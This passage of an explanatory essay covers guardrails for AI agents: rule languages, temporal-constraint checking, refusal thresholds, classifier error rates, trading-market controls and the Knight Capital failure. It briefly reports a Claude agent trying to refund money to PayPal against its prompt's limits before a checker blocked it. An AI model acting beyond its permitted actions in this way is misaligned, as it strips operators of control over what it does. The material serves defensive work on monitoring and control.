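trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the agent makes a transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, substitute a fixed action or have a language model reconsider.

The museum's rule about names outside the calendar would be just as short and would use "publish" as the trigger, but someone would still have to write the program that finds the names.

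In Wang, Poskitt and Sun's tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code from running. It also stopped every hazardous action by robot agents and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did less well, preventing violations in five of eight driving scenarios. In the robot tests, 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazardous actions. If a model drafts the museum's rules, staff should therefore spend most of their time looking for rules it left out.

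Other rules concern the order of actions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give the example of an online shop's customer service agent. Before it can open an order, three things must be true:

1. The agent has already looked up the customer by email address and found a match.
2. The order belongs to that customer.
3. The order exists.

The system Agent-C records each action the agent takes and its result. When the model proposes a new action, a program called a solver checks whether adding it to the record would break any rule. If it would, Agent-C has the model try again.

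Kamath and colleagues tested this on simulated shopping and airline tasks:

| Model | Followed the rules | Completed the task within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 alone | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

In one test, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude's prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but Claude tried to send the money to PayPal. Agent-C blocked the refund, and Claude passed the case to a person.

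The 100% score is expected, since the software blocks every violation of the rules as written, but it doesn't show that the rules covered everything the shop cared about. The rise in completed tasks is more surprising, because blocking actions could easily have made the agents less useful.

At the museum, an ordering rule could require the agent to read the current calendar entry before it writes about an event.

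### Choosing a threshold from normal use

The museum's burst limit of five posts can be too strict or too loose. Suppose staff have checked a log of 1,200 posts from 100 normal days. A program can replay those posts through the token bucket with their original timing and count how many each burst limit would have refused.

The refusal figures in this table are invented. The false-post figures are the most that could appear if staff stop a fault after three hours, with the usual rate of two posts an hour and a 30-minute hold. The last two columns assume that refusing a good post loses five visits and publishing a false closing notice loses 40.

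| Burst limit | Good posts refused in 100 days | False posts per fault | Visits lost per 100 days, one fault every 100 days | Visits lost per 100 days, one fault every 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 6 | 590 | 410 |
| 2 | 30 | 7 | 430 | 220 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 380 | 140 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 410 | 110 |
| 8 | 0 | 13 | 520 | 130 |

A limit of three is best if a fault occurs every 100 days, and a limit of five is best if one occurs every 400 days. The two limits are equally good if a fault occurs every 160 days.

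Staff can get only the second column from the log. The log contains no faults, so they have to estimate how often faults happen and what they look like, but the table shows how much that estimate matters. In both cases here, the difference between limits of three and five is small, and a limit of one is a poor choice.

A log can also miss unusual days. Even if a limit of eight blocks no posts in 100 days, it might still block posts on up to about 3% of days. The museum should check that its log includes the day it announces the spring program.

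A filter that judges content has the same trade-off. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and errs toward blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flagged. In tests on real commands, the results were:

| Setting | Harmless commands blocked | Dangerous commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second column is based on 10,000 commands but the third on only 52, so the third is much less certain.

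A filter for posts would have different error rates, but these show the tradeoff. Suppose the museum's agent writes 4,380 good posts a year and 20 bad ones. The first stage alone would block about 372 good posts and allow one or two bad ones. Both stages together would block about 18 good posts and allow three or four bad ones. If the gate discards the posts it blocks, losing about 350 more good posts to stop two more bad ones is probably a mistake. If it sends them to a person, the stricter setting adds about one post a day to read, which the museum can easily manage. A programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day might not accept interruptions at the same rate.

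### Rules for automated trading

Stock markets have dealt with this problem for years because trading programs send orders faster than anyone can read them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset financial limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates.

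The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that these checks must be automatic whenever an electronic system helps carry out a trade. The broker chooses its own financial limits, but must be ready to explain why it chose them and how it keeps them suitable. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

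*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated automatic executions and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, much as the museum's staff can clear the hold.

Claude Code uses a similar limit. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the program ends.

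The EU rule counts the actions a system takes, while Claude Code and the museum's alarm count the actions they refuse. A slow fault, such as two false posts an hour, never sets off the museum's alarm, but a gate that switches the agent off after 20 posts would stop it within about ten hours. Staff could reset the count each morning so that the 12 posts of a normal day would not reach the limit.

These rules do not guarantee good practice. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued guidance in February because supervision had diverged between countries. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that a 2022 review found firms' checks on orders inconsistent and not always robust.

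### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The market access rule was already in force. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened:

1. Knight stopped using a piece of trading code in 2003 but left it on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the function that told this code when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the code.
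3. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software used the same on-switch as the old code.
4. On 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server switched on the old code, which kept trading because nothing told it to stop.

Knight's faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, or about 19,000 per order. A cap of 100 trades per order would have allowed at most 21,200. Some large orders legitimately need more than 100 trades, so a real cap might have to be higher, but whoever set it would not have needed to foresee a missed server. The SEC made a related criticism that Knight lacked an adequate control to compare the orders leaving this system with those entering it.

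The museum could count posts per calendar entry. If a concert normally gets three posts and the agent submits a tenth, something is probably wrong.

Knight also had warnings. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While the system kept trading, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

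Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. It later agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC's announcement (2013).

An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the agent. EU trading firms must generate alerts within five seconds and regularly test that they can reach staff with enough authority to act, including outside trading hours. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team that the trader does not manage must watch the system.

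The museum needs something simpler. The gate could switch the agent off, then phone a named member of staff, then phone a second person if the first doesn't answer within five minutes. Both people need access to the stop control and permission to use it without asking a manager. Neither should turn the agent back on until someone has found the cause.

### Who may change a rule

The museum will sometimes need to raise a limit. On the day it announces the spring program, for example, the agent may need to publish ten posts in an hour. If one employee can raise the limit from their phone and forget to lower it again, the limit will protect the museum only until the next busy day.

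In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports that some firms changed limits without approval, recorded no reason for the change or never returned a temporary limit to its old value. It recommends a process for requesting, approving and recording each increase, and for restoring the limit afterwards.

EU law is stricter about individual exceptions. If a firm wants to submit an order that its controls have blocked, the risk team must check it and a designated person must authorize it. The exception must be temporary and apply only to that trade.

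For the museum, this could mean:

- The agent can request a change but cannot make one.
- One person proposes a higher limit and another approves it.
- Every temporary increase ends automatically at midnight.
- Anyone on duty can lower a limit or stop the agent alone.

The last rule is deliberately less strict than the others. A mistaken stop delays a few posts, whereas a mistaken increase can release many.

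FINRA also distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order completely, from soft blocks, which staff can release after a review. Staff can get into the habit of releasing soft blocks without reading them. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released each order and that a supervisor separately check the reasons.

### Reading a sample

Rules need checking against what the agent publishes. A large operator can't read every post, but it can read a random sample. If 1% of posts are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one wrong post.

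Checking a random sample of posts is a good way to find a recurring fault but a poor way to find a single mistake. The museum publishes about 84 posts a week. If staff read ten at random, they have a 12% chance of picking a false post when there is only one, and a 65% chance of picking at least one when there are eight. The chance of catching an error may be lower, because a reader may not notice that a post is false.

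Staff should sample refused posts as well, or a rule that blocks good announcements can stay in place for months.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

The main objection to rule-setting is that people write rules for faults they have already imagined. In October 2011, for example, ten months before Knight's large loss, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a check of test data to its disaster recovery checklist, but the SEC found that the firm did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

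Dekker and Woods make a similar point about air traffic, where a fixed trigger, such as the number of aircraft in an area, can miss less obvious ways that trouble develops. They also distinguish a problem from an exception, which is a judgment that whoever is dealing with the problem won't manage. Rules are much easier to write for problems than for exceptions.

The person who sets the rules can partly solve this by preferring rules about totals, such as the count of posts per event and the daily switch-off. Such rules would have worked against Knight's fault even if nobody had predicted it. But they still let a single bad post through, and a rule about content can catch that post only if the rule's author thought of something similar.

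A person reading every message might catch a problem the rules didn't anticipate, though defenders of rules reply that people miss things too. In Anthropic's test, the testers approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands. That is strong evidence against relying on a tired reviewer, but it doesn't show that rules are better at catching surprises, because the commands were clearly dangerous and Anthropic had built its classifier to recognize that kind of command.

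Suppose a visitor dies in one of the galleries, and the next morning the agent publishes a cheerful invitation to a party in the same room. Every fact in the post is correct. No rule is likely to cover this case, but almost anyone who works at the museum would have cancelled the post.

The museum publishes only 12 posts a day, so it can use the rules and also have a person read each post. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. For an operator that sends 1,000 messages a day, spending two minutes on each would take more than 33 hours, or four full-time readers checking about 250 messages each. Anthropic's testers were already missing about 95% of dangerous commands after reviewing 50.
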